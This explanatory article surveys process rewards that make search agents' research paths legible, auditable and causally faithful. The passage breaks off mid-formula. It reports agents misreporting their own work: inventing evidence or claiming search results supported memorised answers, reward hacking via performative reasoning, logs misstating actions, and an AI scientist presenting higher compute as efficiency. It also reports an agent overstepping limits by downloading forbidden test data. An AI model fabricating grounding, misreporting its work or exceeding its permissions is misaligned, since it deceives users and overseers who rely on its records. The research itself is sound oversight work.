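# Process rewards for legible and auditable search by AI agents

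## Search agents, their research paths and rewards for single steps

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by repeatedly querying a search tool and reasoning over the results. Search agents grew out of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches documents once and the model writes its answer from them. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the difference is that a search agent decides for itself when to search, how to word the query and what to do with the results. The full record of one attempt (reasoning, queries, retrieved text and final answer, in order) is the agent's research path, or trajectory.

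Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. They let the model attempt a question, score the attempt and adjust the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the score depends only on the final answer. Other methods also score the steps in between, such as a query, a choice of source or a remark about a passage. Developers use these step scores, called process rewards, to get more right answers, and many also want research paths that a person can follow and check.

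### The loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the agent that later work usually builds on. The agent's text consists of four kinds of block, each enclosed in opening and closing tags. A think block holds the model's reasoning, a search block a query, an information block the search engine's results, and an answer block the final answer. The model writes every block except the information block.

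The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it closes a search block or an answer block. When it closes a search block, the surrounding program pauses it, sends the query to the search engine and adds the top results to the text in an information block. The model then continues from the longer text. If the model stops without producing either a search or an answer, the program inserts a sentence telling it to rethink, and the loop continues. The run ends when the model closes an answer block or reaches its limit on actions. Jin and colleagues instructed the model to reason whenever it received new information and allowed any number of searches, but they deliberately did not prescribe what the reasoning should contain.

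*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives an example of this loop. An agent was asked which political party the sixth governor of Hawaii, described as having passed bills to help with global warming, belonged to. The agent uses slightly different tags from Search-R1, but the steps are described here with Search-R1's blocks. In the first think block, the agent notes that it lacks the governor's name, and it then searches for who the sixth governor was. The information block returns a passage on Linda Lingle, governor from 2002 to 2010. In the next think block, the agent identifies Lingle as the governor. It then searches for her party, finds it in the second passage, and writes "Republican" in the answer block. The first passage doesn't mention a party, but without it the agent would not have known whose party to look up.

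Search-R1 is small and old by the standards of late 2026. Jin and colleagues used models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and three passages per query. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test designed to limit how much memory can help, search the live web, open whole pages and run code. But agents still alternate between writing and calling tools in two of the three settings of *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, with up to 25 research steps per question.

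### From a score to an update

An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on whether the final answer is right. Search-R1 gives a reward of 1 if the agent's answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. On the Hawaii question, "Republican" earns 1 regardless of the steps that led to it. The rule takes little compute and leaves little to dispute, but it is a crude test even of the answer. Asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, Search-R1 retrieved a passage describing the album as self-titled and answered "Weezer". The reference answer was the nickname, "The Blue Album", so "Weezer" did not match.

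A step reward is a score for a single step in an agent's research path. The grader that assigns it may be a fixed rule, a trained reward model or a language model acting as judge. On the Hawaii path, the grader might reward the first query for retrieving a passage that names the governor, and the next think block for containing only claims that the passage supports.

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule for choosing the next token (a small piece of text). The training program turns each score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse an attempt or step did than the others it is compared with. Training then makes the tokens in that attempt or step more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Other terms in the training objective keep each change small and the policy close to a reference model.

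Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, computes the advantage by sampling several attempts at the same question and comparing them with one another. For attempt i, with reward rᵢ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the policy tries the Hawaii question four times and gets it right once, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempt then receives an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four attempts are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. An outcome reward therefore doesn't distinguish a careful path from a lucky one when both end in the right answer.

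The outcome version of GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, so a right answer strengthens a useless query as much as the query that found the evidence. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for step rewards, which normalizes the step scores across the whole group and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. If three steps have normalized scores of +1, −1 and +0.5, their tokens receive +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. An early query can thus earn credit for what it made possible. The step version reached higher accuracy than the outcome version in the mathematical experiments, but this does not show whether the reasoning became a better account of how the model got its answers.

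Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 with GRPO and with an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a second network to estimate the expected score. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many training steps, while PPO stayed stable. With both methods, they left the information blocks out of the update because the model had not written them. Without this masking, the average exact-match score across seven question sets fell from 0.431 to 0.343. Masking also means that the reward can act only on text the model wrote, which includes the think blocks.

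Outcome rewards work well enough that developers still use them. The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 scored 0.431, compared with 0.304 for ordinary RAG, and it learned to search more often as training went on. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes a newer agent trained with GRPO and an outcome reward. One language model judges all the answers, and a second rejudges the uncertain cases.

Two of Search-R1's published samples show the problem. In one, the agent had to say whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II was older. It searched for Hoyer's birth year, got back a passage it had already seen, and wrote that it had found the date December 7, 1973. The passages, which are printed in shortened form, contain no such date. In the other, the agent had to name the director of a film starring Steve Cochran and Ray Teal. It wrote that it had found both men in Sam Peckinpah's *The Wild Bunch*, which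 nothing in the printed passages supports. Both paths seem to have the same fault, but the first earned a reward of 1 because its answer was right, and the second earned 0 because its answer was wrong.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes two habits that such scoring allows, the lucky hallucination and the shortcut that uses part of the question and ignores its other conditions. The Hawaii path is a mild case of the shortcut, since the agent never checked the bills on global warming. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) made a broader measurement in *Beyond Correctness*, where a language model judged whether each think block made proper use of the text just retrieved. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, Search-R1 scored only 0.564.

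It is less clear whether outcome-only training makes citations worse. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that three agents trained this way misattributed at about the same rate as their base model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that fabricated citations rose from 4.78% to 56.66%, but that result concerns general post-training.

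### Legible, auditable, grounded, causally faithful

A better research path can mean any of four things, and rewarding one does not necessarily improve the others.

A path is legible if a person can follow what the agent did and the reasons it gives for doing so. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) requires that a typical reader can follow the reasoning without outside help, even if the reasoning is wrong. It separately scores completeness, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes an average score on a scale from 0 to 4, and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different definitions.

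A reader can follow an argument and still fail to notice that it is wrong. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three language models some code, another model's security analysis of it, and the reference answer. In one case the jury unanimously accepted an explanation of a buffer overflow that human reviewers rejected as technically impossible. Across three tested models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Li and colleagues argue that researchers should supply separate evidence for each property they claim, a practice that is also useful for search agents.

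A path is auditable if a third party can check each claim in it against its source. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that a log of actions is not enough. A list of queries and retrieved pages shows what the agent did, but the auditor must still work out which passage is supposed to support which sentence. The Hawaii path becomes auditable when the record links the governor's name to the first passage and her party to the second.

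A claim is grounded if the retrieved or cited text supports it. An auditable path may still be badly grounded, because an auditor can follow every link and find that the passages don't support the claims. Researchers often automate the comparison of claims and passages with an entailment check, a program that tests whether one text supports the claim made in another. "Republican" passes such a check against the second Hawaii passage, but the sentence about *The Wild Bunch* would fail against the passages printed with it.

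A path is causally faithful if its recorded evidence and reasoning actually determined the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines faithfulness for single citations. The model must have retrieved the cited document, and the document must support the statement and have had a causal effect on it. Earlier evaluations had mostly checked only for support. In the paper's example, a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or already had it from training and then looked for a document that agreed. The paper calls the second case post-rationalization.

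The Hawaii path can go wrong in this way. Suppose the model had learned during its original training that the sixth governor was Linda Lingle and that she was a Republican. (Knowledge held before any retrieval is called parametric knowledge.) It could still issue both queries, receive both passages and write every word of the path described above. The path would be legible, because a person could follow it, auditable, because an auditor could trace each claim to its passage, and grounded, because both passages would support what the agent drew from them. But the agent would still answer "Republican" without the passages, so the path is not how it got the answer.

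Faithfulness can also hold for one step and fail for the next. If the model had known Lingle's party but not that she was the sixth governor, it would have needed only the first passage. An entailment check on the final answer would instead credit the second passage, since only that one mentions a party. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues consider another variant, in which the agent learns Lingle's party from a passage at the first step, so that a later passage on the same point is "real evidence and causally inert".

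Someone who only wants a single well-sourced fact, such as the party, seems to have no reason to care whether the agent needed the second passage, because it supports the answer either way. It matters more when the agent's memory may be wrong or out of date. An agent that searches to confirm what it already believes will tend to cite whatever agrees, so a reader learns little from the citation about what the other sources contained. The reader also can't tell from the path what the agent would have done with a passage that contradicted its belief.

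*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested for that directly by replacing a fact in the passages retrieved by RAG systems with a false one and asking the question again. In the Hawaii example, this would mean changing "Republican" to "Democratic" in the passages and checking which party the model named. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory, so most answers followed the passages. But in the four larger models, at least 89% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, and an entailment check separated them from the rest no better than chance. The rates depend on the set-up (for one model, the rate ranged from 4.6% to 16.3% as the false dates moved further from the true ones), and these systems did not write their own queries, so the results do not carry over directly to search agents.

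### What a step reward can change

A step reward makes the text of high-scoring steps more likely, but a policy can produce such text in more than one way. It may learn to write better queries, read the results more closely and base its answers on them. It may also keep answering from memory while learning to write think blocks that restate the latest passage and cite it neatly. A grader that is given only the written path gives both the same score.

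A memory-driven path is performative, meaning that it meets the grader's criteria but did not produce the answer. If the designers wanted the agent to base its answer on evidence, training towards such paths is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what they meant it to measure. The central question about step rewards is whether rewarding visible steps changes how the agent reaches its answers or only what it writes down. To find out, researchers have to remove or alter the evidence and see whether the answer changes, because the same grader could give a higher score in either case.

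## What a research path must record for others to check it

A reward can score only what the path records, and Search-R1's format does not record where a claim came from. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Search-R1 was asked where the United States and France signed the Louisiana Purchase. It retrieved three passages about the purchase, none of which mentioned Paris, and then wrote that it knew the answer was Paris from the search results. The answer is right, but the source given in the think block is wrong, and a reader would have to read all three passages to notice.

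Two training methods from 2026 change the format first and then attach rewards to it. SOAR makes the agent keep what it remembers apart from what it retrieved. FactAgent makes the agent record each fact it takes from a passage as a separate step.

### Separating memory from evidence

SOAR (source-aware reinforcement learning) keeps Search-R1's loop but changes what happens after a query. While the search engine fetches three passages, the program also sends the query to the model in a context that contains none of the path so far. It uses a fixed prompt to ask the model to list a set number of one-sentence facts from its own knowledge and not to guess. Both results go into the information block, with the recalled sentences under "internal" and the passages under "external". Just before answering, the agent writes another block with one word, "internal" or "external", to declare which source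 it is using.

The fresh context matters because a model with its unfinished argument in context might generate whatever facts the argument needed and present them as recalled. On the Hawaii question, the block after the second query might list Linda Lingle's party under "internal" and the passage stating the same fact under "external".

The reward has three parts:

R = (1 if the answer is right) + 0.2 × (1 if the format is valid) + 0.1 × (1 if the answer matches the declared source)

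The program checks the last part by testing whether the answer exactly matches the text under the declared label. Huang and colleagues also tried a language model as the checker, but it raised average accuracy only from 0.416 to 0.419, so they kept exact matching, which takes less computation. A right answer earns 1.3 with a matching label and 1.2 with a mismatched one, and a wrong answer with a matching label earns 0.3.

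A bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose all five attempts at a question are right and one has a mismatched label. The mean reward is 1.28 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the four matching attempts each get an advantage of +0.5 and the mismatched one gets −2. With an outcome reward alone, all five would get an advantage of zero. The label therefore matters most on questions that the agent already answers correctly.

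A matching label is still weak evidence about what the agent used. If the recalled sentences and the passages both contain "Republican", either label earns the bonus, and a reader learns nothing from it about which one produced the answer. The format is more useful when memory and evidence disagree, because the answer can then match only one of them and a reader can see which one the agent followed. The single label also covers the whole path, so an agent that remembered the governor's name but read her party in a passage has no way to declare that. (Proof-of-Use, another training method, asks for finer declarations, with one field for whether a result was helpful and another for the passages the agent refers to.)

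Huang and colleagues' main concern is what they call evidence fabrication, meaning reasoning that is not grounded in the information the agent has. They gave each path to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and asked whether the reasoning or the answer depended on facts stated in the information block, regardless of whether the answer was right. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the fabrication rates were:

| Training | Right answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
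|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 7.57% | 24.14% | 16.08% |
| SOAR's format without the matching bonus | 2.75% | 10.79% | 6.75% |
| Full SOAR | 1.34% | 6.92% | 4.05% |

More than three quarters of the drop came with the format, before Huang and colleagues added the matching bonus, although they call the reward the primary driver of the improvement. Part of that drop may come from how it was measured. The judge looks at facts in the information block, which in SOAR includes sentences the model itself recalled. If SOAR had recalled Paris under "internal" and then used it, the judge could count the claim as grounded, whereas the same claim from Search-R1 counts as fabricated. Human checkers agreed with 197 of the judge's 200 verdicts, but they applied the same criteria. The fall from 6.75% to 4.05% is easier to interpret because both agents used the same format.

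Other results also suggest that SOAR changed more than the wording. The agent searched more as training went on, settling at about 1.6 searches per question, and it became more accurate. Its average exact match over seven question sets was 0.414, compared with 0.372 for Search-R1. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.448 for SOAR and 0.415 for Search-R1. In one published pair of paths, the agents had to decide which of two films came out first, and the first search covered only one of them. Search-R1 invented a date of 1978 for the missing film and got the answer wrong, while SOAR searched again and found both dates.

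Huang and colleagues also trained the agents with misleading passages in 5% of the examples, choosing questions the model could answer from memory. This setup rewards an agent for distrusting its sources. Search-R1's fabrication rate rose by 2.15 percentage points and SOAR's by 0.33. The experiment shows that SOAR's training is fairly robust to bad data, but not whether a finished agent's answer would change if someone altered the passage behind it.

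### Writing each fact down before using it

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes FactAgent, which can take three kinds of action. A search action sends a query and gets passages back. An assert action takes facts from those passages and adds them to a list called the fact store. Each entry has a subject, a relation, an object and a short summary of the evidence. An answer action ends the run.

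At each step the agent sees only the question, the fact store and the latest search result, which the next search overwrites. On the Hawaii question, the agent would search for the sixth governor and assert something like (Linda Lingle, sixth governor of, Hawaii). By the time it reads about her party, it can no longer see the first passage, so her name can reach the final answer only through the fact store or the model's own memory.

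This makes the fact store more likely to have influenced the answer than a citation the agent adds after settling on one. The design was meant to save space (by the eighth turn, an agent with the full history reads nearly four times as much text), but it also prevents one way that unrecorded evidence could influence the answer. The model's parametric knowledge could still do so.

The reward for a fact depends on how often attempts that contain it succeed. The program samples six attempts at a question, groups facts that mean the same thing, and computes for each group of facts:

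V = (S + 0.5) / (N + 1) − share of all attempts that were right

N is the number of attempts that asserted the fact, and S is how many of those were right. The added constants keep a single lucky attempt from producing an extreme value. If three of the six Hawaii attempts are right, and those three and one wrong attempt assert the governor's name, then V = 3.5/5 − 0.5 = +0.2. A fact that appears only in one wrong attempt gets 0.5/2 − 0.5 = −0.25.

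The program adds up the values of the distinct facts in the store, applies tanh to keep the total between −1 and 1, and rewards each assert action by how much it changes the result. This is a form of potential-based shaping, a technique meant to leave the best policy unchanged. Rewording a fact earns nothing, because both versions belong to the same group.

An agent can assert a useful fact only if an earlier query found it, so the program passes 20% of the fact's reward back to the search that returned the passage. In the Hawaii example, the governor's name earns a reward of about 0.197 as the first fact in the store. The assert action keeps 0.158 and the search receives 0.039. The program then halves these amounts and adds them to the ordinary advantage for the final answer. To pass the credit back, the program needs a link from each fact to the search that found it, which an auditor would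 also want.

An agent that answers with an empty fact store gets an outcome reward of zero, even if the answer is right. This removes the incentive to answer from memory without recording anything. However, *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* describes no check that an asserted fact follows from the retrieved text, so the recorded facts may still be ungrounded. For example, an agent that already knows Lingle was a Republican could assert it after an irrelevant search, and the fact would gain value because attempts containing it tend to succeed.

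With a 7-billion-parameter model, FactAgent answered 51.2% of questions exactly right, compared with 48.0% for the strongest competing method and 43.2% for Search-R1. The score fell to 45.4% without credit passed back to searches, and to 40.5% without any step rewards. Unlike with SOAR, the format alone did not help, since FactAgent trained only on outcomes did worse than Search-R1.

The researchers also checked what the agent wrote down. On HotpotQA questions supplied with the relevant passages, they had another model extract reference facts and measured what share of them the agent saved to its store. That share rose by nearly 40% relative to its starting level during training with step rewards, but showed no clear rise with outcome rewards alone. So the step rewards taught the agent to record more of the evidence it needed. The measure does not count any unsupported facts the agent recorded.

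### Where logs and reference lists fall short

A person who checks a finished path usually gets a log of the agent's actions and a list of references. The log may be wrong if the agent wrote the descriptions in it. In a preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the listed action and the one the agent carried out. In one case, the agent listed a click on July 4 as the start date of a trip, but the screenshot showed July 9. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant accepted a log entry for three items added to a food order when the browser showed two. A program can prevent such mismatches by recording the actual calls and results itself, as Search-R1's program does with the information blocks.

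Even in an accurate log, most steps are irrelevant to the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled 1,177 steps from 96 runs by web agents and found that a reader needed only 25% of the steps to trace or verify the answer. The rest were page loads, abandoned searches and failed clicks.

Even the relevant log entries may omit the reason for a conclusion. Rasheed and colleagues describe a run in which The AI Scientist, an automated research system, tried to reduce the computation needed to train a network without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but used 23% more computation, and its paper presented this as improved efficiency. The logs recorded which code ran and what it produced, but not why the system treated higher accuracy as efficiency, and evaluators spent hours working out what had happened. A written reason would have exposed the substitution much sooner,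 even if the system had made it up afterwards. A record can therefore help people find errors without showing what actually caused the system's conclusion.

Reference lists have a different weakness: the sources may not support the claims. Search engines that rank passages by similarity return text about the same subject as a claim, whether it supports or contradicts the claim. Rasheed and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. In the user study for *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked AI answers against documents, sometimes with passages selected by ordinary retrieval. One participant complained, "This looks more like a search result than provenance." Participants often went back to keyword search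 when they had these passages or no passages at all.

### Four measures of auditability

Rasheed and colleagues propose storing the path as a graph. Its nodes are sources (with the excerpt and the time of retrieval), reasoning steps and final claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a "supports" link also has a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly one text entails the other. They define four measures for the graph and illustrate three with an invented example. In it, an agent retrieves four sources and makes three claims about whether retrieval improves factual accuracy. One version of the agent attaches sources directly to claims, and the other also records the reasoning in between.

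| Measure | How to compute it | Sources attached directly | Reasoning recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources, divided by all claims | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose entailment score passes a threshold, divided by all citations | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the agent reports, divided by all such conflicts | 0 | 1.0 |
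| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, given the graph and the sources | no value | no value |

A research path can easily have complete coverage but unsound citations. If the Hawaii agent links "Republican" to the first passage, coverage is complete, but the citation fails the soundness test because the passage names Lingle but no party. An entailment check can automate this test, but someone has to choose its threshold, which depends on the field.

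Contradiction transparency counts only conflicts among the sources the agent retrieved. An agent that searches for pages supporting its initial answer will find few conflicts and can score high by reporting all of them. A high score is therefore reassuring only if the agent also looked for opposing evidence, which a person can judge from its queries but not from the score.

Audit effort is the measure closest to what a human checker cares about. Rasheed and colleagues count an agent as auditable only if verifying its claims takes much less effort than producing them, without rerunning experiments or piecing the reasoning together from logs. They report no timings, but suggest counting the steps and sources behind each claim as a substitute that is easier to measure. An agent could improve that count by leaving out steps that a reader needs.

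All four measures assess only the record, so even perfect scores do not show that a path is causally faithful.

### Planted errors and a second agent

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a detailed record helps anyone catch mistakes. The research system it describes analyses data as well as searching the literature, so its paths are longer and more varied than a search agent's. After every query, the system saves a checkpoint containing the agents' conversations, intermediate results and running report. It also keeps every version of its code. A separate "audit agent" can read but not change these records, and can answer a person's questions about them.

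In the human study, the researchers had a paper written from one of the system's runs on predicting the effects of protein mutations and planted 36 errors in it. They left out errors that were obvious or nearly impossible to find in the time allowed. Eight participants, split at random into two groups of four, had an hour to review the paper. The code group got the paper and the code and could not use AI tools. The audit group also got the checkpoints and the audit agent.

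Members of the audit group found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 in the code group. Of the 33 problems the audit group reported, 14 matched a planted error, compared with 1 of the code group's 21. The other reports could be false alarms or real faults that nobody had planted.

The difference is large, but the groups differed both in the record they had and in whether they had AI help. A third group with the code and an ordinary AI assistant would have shown how much the checkpoints contributed. With four people per group, one unusually good reviewer could move the averages a lot. Even with the audit agent, a typical participant missed about nine tenths of the planted errors in an hour.

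A second experiment better isolates the effect of the record, though it has no human checkers. The researchers took 50 claims from each of three systems' reports on classifying variable stars: DiscoveryAgent, another AI scientist called Kosmos, and a general coding agent. They falsified 25 of each 50, for example by changing a number, removing a caveat or describing a validation that never happened, and repeated this with five different selections. An AI auditor then used each system's own records to try to identify the false claims.

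They scored the auditor by F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims that it flagged. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's records. It scored lower on the other two systems' records, and weaker auditor models fell further behind. When it had only the reports, its scores dropped to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.667, so the reports alone were almost useless for finding false claims.

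The auditors' misses show that a record's organisation matters as well as its completeness. Kosmos's report gave the share of stars with data in one colour band as 58.7%, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors caught the error, because the data summary pointed to another file for the true figure instead of stating it. All three auditors of the coding agent missed the removal of a warning about reusing validation data. The evidence was in the record but scattered across separate experiments.

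The claims also differed between systems, and some may have been easier to check. Queen and colleagues had other models rate how hard each claim was to check, without showing them which system it came from, and DiscoveryAgent kept its lead after they adjusted for difficulty. The benchmark measures whether a report agrees with its record, so a report that faithfully repeats a mistake in the record passes.

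The audit agent found one serious mistake that nobody had planted. It traced some cached predictions in the protein run to a download of the held-out test data, which the system had been told to avoid, and identified the round of the download. The researchers restored the checkpoint from before that round, tightened the controls and reran the rest.

### How long people take to check

Several studies have timed people while they check agents' work, usually to compare two ways of displaying the same run. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 people either ordinary materials or an interface that reopens the evidence pages with the agent's filters and scroll position intact. People took less time and reported less effort with the interface, but the comparison included only tasks completed correctly, so it left out cases where someone quickly accepted a wrong answer. *From Watching to Steering* (2026)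 compared a visual display with the plain logs of a coding agent, using ten recorded runs and one question about each, and found that people answered faster and more accurately with the display. *AgentGUI* (2026) measured how quickly and accurately eight people located information in longer runs.

In the last of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people judged whether an agent's answers were right, using either the existing display or a new one that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the new display, they found errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their overall accuracy hardly changed. They were also more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error (by 0.85 standard deviations). Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

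Rewarding agents for paths that are easier to read may help readers find mistakes, but it may also lead them to believe there are none. Saving readers time is a good result only if they still catch at least as many errors.

Readers may also skip the check. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in AI answers about scholarly papers to evidence, and gave participants around twenty minutes for their tasks. More than half mentioned time pressure, and one said it had made them rely on the AI more and check less. Agent runs can be much larger than these tasks. In the study for *Atlas* (2026), an interface for reviewing research runs, a run lasted 84 minutes on average and left about 170 saved items.

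All of these studies varied the display without changing the agent's training. No known study has compared how long people take to check paths from a search agent trained to be legible with how long they take on paths from one trained only on outcomes. Claims that legibility training makes checking easier therefore rest on automatic graders or readers' ratings. A direct test would show people both kinds of path in the same display, include wrong answers, and measure how many errors people catch and how long they take.

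## Rewards for the queries an agent writes

Queries are the easiest part of a research path to check. The program normally sends the search engine exactly what the agent wrote, so a reader can run the same search. The sequence of queries should also show how the agent approached the question. But agents trained only on outcomes often repeat or garble their queries.

In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained Search-R1-style agents with an exact-match reward. They looked for three faults: answering without any search, sending the same query twice, and sending an invalid search, such as one with a broken tag or only punctuation. The 3-billion-parameter agent committed at least one fault in 23.36% of its attempts. It answered 19.78% of those attempts correctly, compared with 52.04% of the rest. For the 7-billion-parameter agent, the figures were 17.4% and 56.9%. The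 faults may not cause the whole gap, because a hard question can lead to both repeated queries and a wrong answer.

Several training methods now reward the queries themselves. Depending on the method, the reward is based on whether the agent needed to search, whether the query was new and useful, what its results contained, or which evidence it was the first to find.

### Whether the agent needed to search

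Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, divide the agent's reasoning into steps. In each step the agent either searches or relies on its own knowledge, and then writes a conclusion. If the agent searched, the program puts the query to the same model as a standalone question, without the search engine. A second model compares the reply with the step's conclusion, and if they agree, the step counts as over-search. If the agent did not search, a verifier model checks the step's reasoning and conclusion, and an error counts as under-search. All other steps are good steps. The reward for the whole attempt is:

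R = 0.8 × A + 0.2 × F + 0.4 × A × F × (good steps / all steps)

A is 1 if the answer is correct, and F is 1 if the format is valid. An attempt with a correct answer, a valid format and three good steps out of four earns 1.3. An attempt with a wrong answer earns at most 0.2, however sensible its searches were.

In a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO, the bonus for good steps cut over-search from 5.2% to 2.3% of the steps with a search. Under-search fell from 43.3% to 32.6% of the steps without one, and accuracy rose from 61.2% to 67.2%. (The larger drop that Wu and colleagues highlight, from over 27%, starts from agents in earlier work.)

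The two checks work best together. When Wu and colleagues penalised only over-search in a 3-billion-parameter agent, under-search rose from 47.5% to 52.7% and accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.8%. Penalising only under-search raised accuracy to 63.3%, and penalising both raised it to 64.1%.

The over-search penalty discourages searches that would only find a citation for a claim the model already makes from memory, which is a drawback for readers who want sources. If the model can state from memory that Linda Lingle was a Republican, a search for her party counts as needless, even though it would have given the reader a passage to check. The agent learns to state her party without searching, though the format does at least show that the claim came from memory.

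Unlike most query rewards, HiPRAG's re-asking test checks what the model would have said without the search. But it is a loose test of causal faithfulness, because the model answers the query out of context, and a matching answer shows only that it could have answered without the passage, not that it ignored the passage.

### Whether the query was new and useful

A small omission in a query can make an agent's attempt fail. *SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to name the actor in *An Annapolis Story* who was born on February 15, 1914. The agent correctly suspected Kevin McCarthy and searched for "birthdate of Kevin McCarthy", but the search returned a politician of the same name born in 1965, so the agent dropped the right answer. When the word "actor" was added to the query, the search returned the right Kevin McCarthy.

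SmartSearch gives each query two scores of 0 or 1:

Novelty = 1 if at most K of the retrieved documents appeared in earlier rounds

Usefulness = 1 if a grader model finds that the query's aim was necessary and that the results contain what it was looking for

A query is good only if both scores are 1. In the example, the search for McCarthy's birthdate fails on usefulness because its results describe someone else. The attempt's reward, apart from a small format term, is:

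R = max(1 − γ × bad queries, lower limit) if the answer is right

R = min(γ × good queries, upper limit) if the answer is wrong

For instance, if γ were 0.1 and neither limit applied, a right answer with two bad queries would earn 0.8, and a wrong answer with three good queries would earn 0.3.

Comparing documents catches repetition that comparing wording would miss, such as a paraphrased query that returns the same pages. The usefulness score depends more on judgement. It comes from a small model that was trained on a larger model's verdicts and matched human annotators on just over 80% of queries. This grader's prompt includes the reference answer, which the agent did not have when it wrote the query, so the grader may rate a sensible query as unnecessary when it ruled out a wrong candidate.

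SmartSearch answered an average of 37.5% of questions exactly right across four question sets, compared with 30.1% for the strongest competing method. Only a small part of that lead came from the reward in reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, where adding it to ordinary GRPO raised the average from 34.8% to 35.8%. The rest of that stage's gain came when a second model also rewrote bad queries and the agent continued from the new ones. The query scores helped more in the first stage, where the agent learned by imitating example paths. Keeping only examples in which every query was good raised the average from 28.7% to 31.7% while using 60% of the training data.

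### What the results contain

A simpler approach ignores the query's wording and aim and looks only at what the search engine returned. Wang and colleagues score all of an attempt's searches together:

R = 1 if an accepted answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text, and 0 otherwise

Their method, DeSA, trains the agent first on this recall reward and then on exact match. With the 3-billion-parameter agent, 23.36% of attempts had a search fault under outcome-only training, compared with 14.60% after DeSA's first stage and 6.96% after its second. The final agent also answered more questions correctly (40.33%, up from 36.0%). The second stage used only an outcome reward, so outcome rewards do not always make queries worse. They seem to do less harm once an agent knows how to search.

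The recall reward works only for a while. After about 50 training steps, the agent's answers suddenly got worse, even though its searches kept finding the right answer more often. The agent had learned to retrieve the right answer at the expense of stating it, so Wang and colleagues end the first stage just before the decline.

Another variant subtracted 0.2 from the reward of any attempt with a search fault. This made the queries look better, with faults in only 5.09% of attempts after the first stage. But the agent's searches found the right answer less often during training, and its final score, averaged over seven question sets, was 0.347 instead of 0.363.

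Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QREF*, look for particular people, places and other entities in the results. They first examined 300 paths from WebSailor, a web-search agent that sends several queries at a time. A language model judged 47.04% of the query batches faulty because they left out a condition the agent had already worked out, were too vague, or asked the same thing several times. Of the 41 paths with no faulty batch, 26.8% ended in a right answer, compared with 6.2% of the others. Question difficulty may explain part of this gap, since hard questions tend to produce longer paths, which have more chances to include a faulty batch.

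QREF leaves the agent as it is and trains a separate model, the refiner, to rewrite its queries. For each search step in the training data, annotators or a program must supply the entities that the agent should find. A query finds an entity if enough of its results mention it (three out of ten in the experiments). The program runs both the original and the rewritten queries and computes:

R = (1.0 × recovered + 0.1 × preserved − 0.8 × lost − 0.2 × missed) / expected entities

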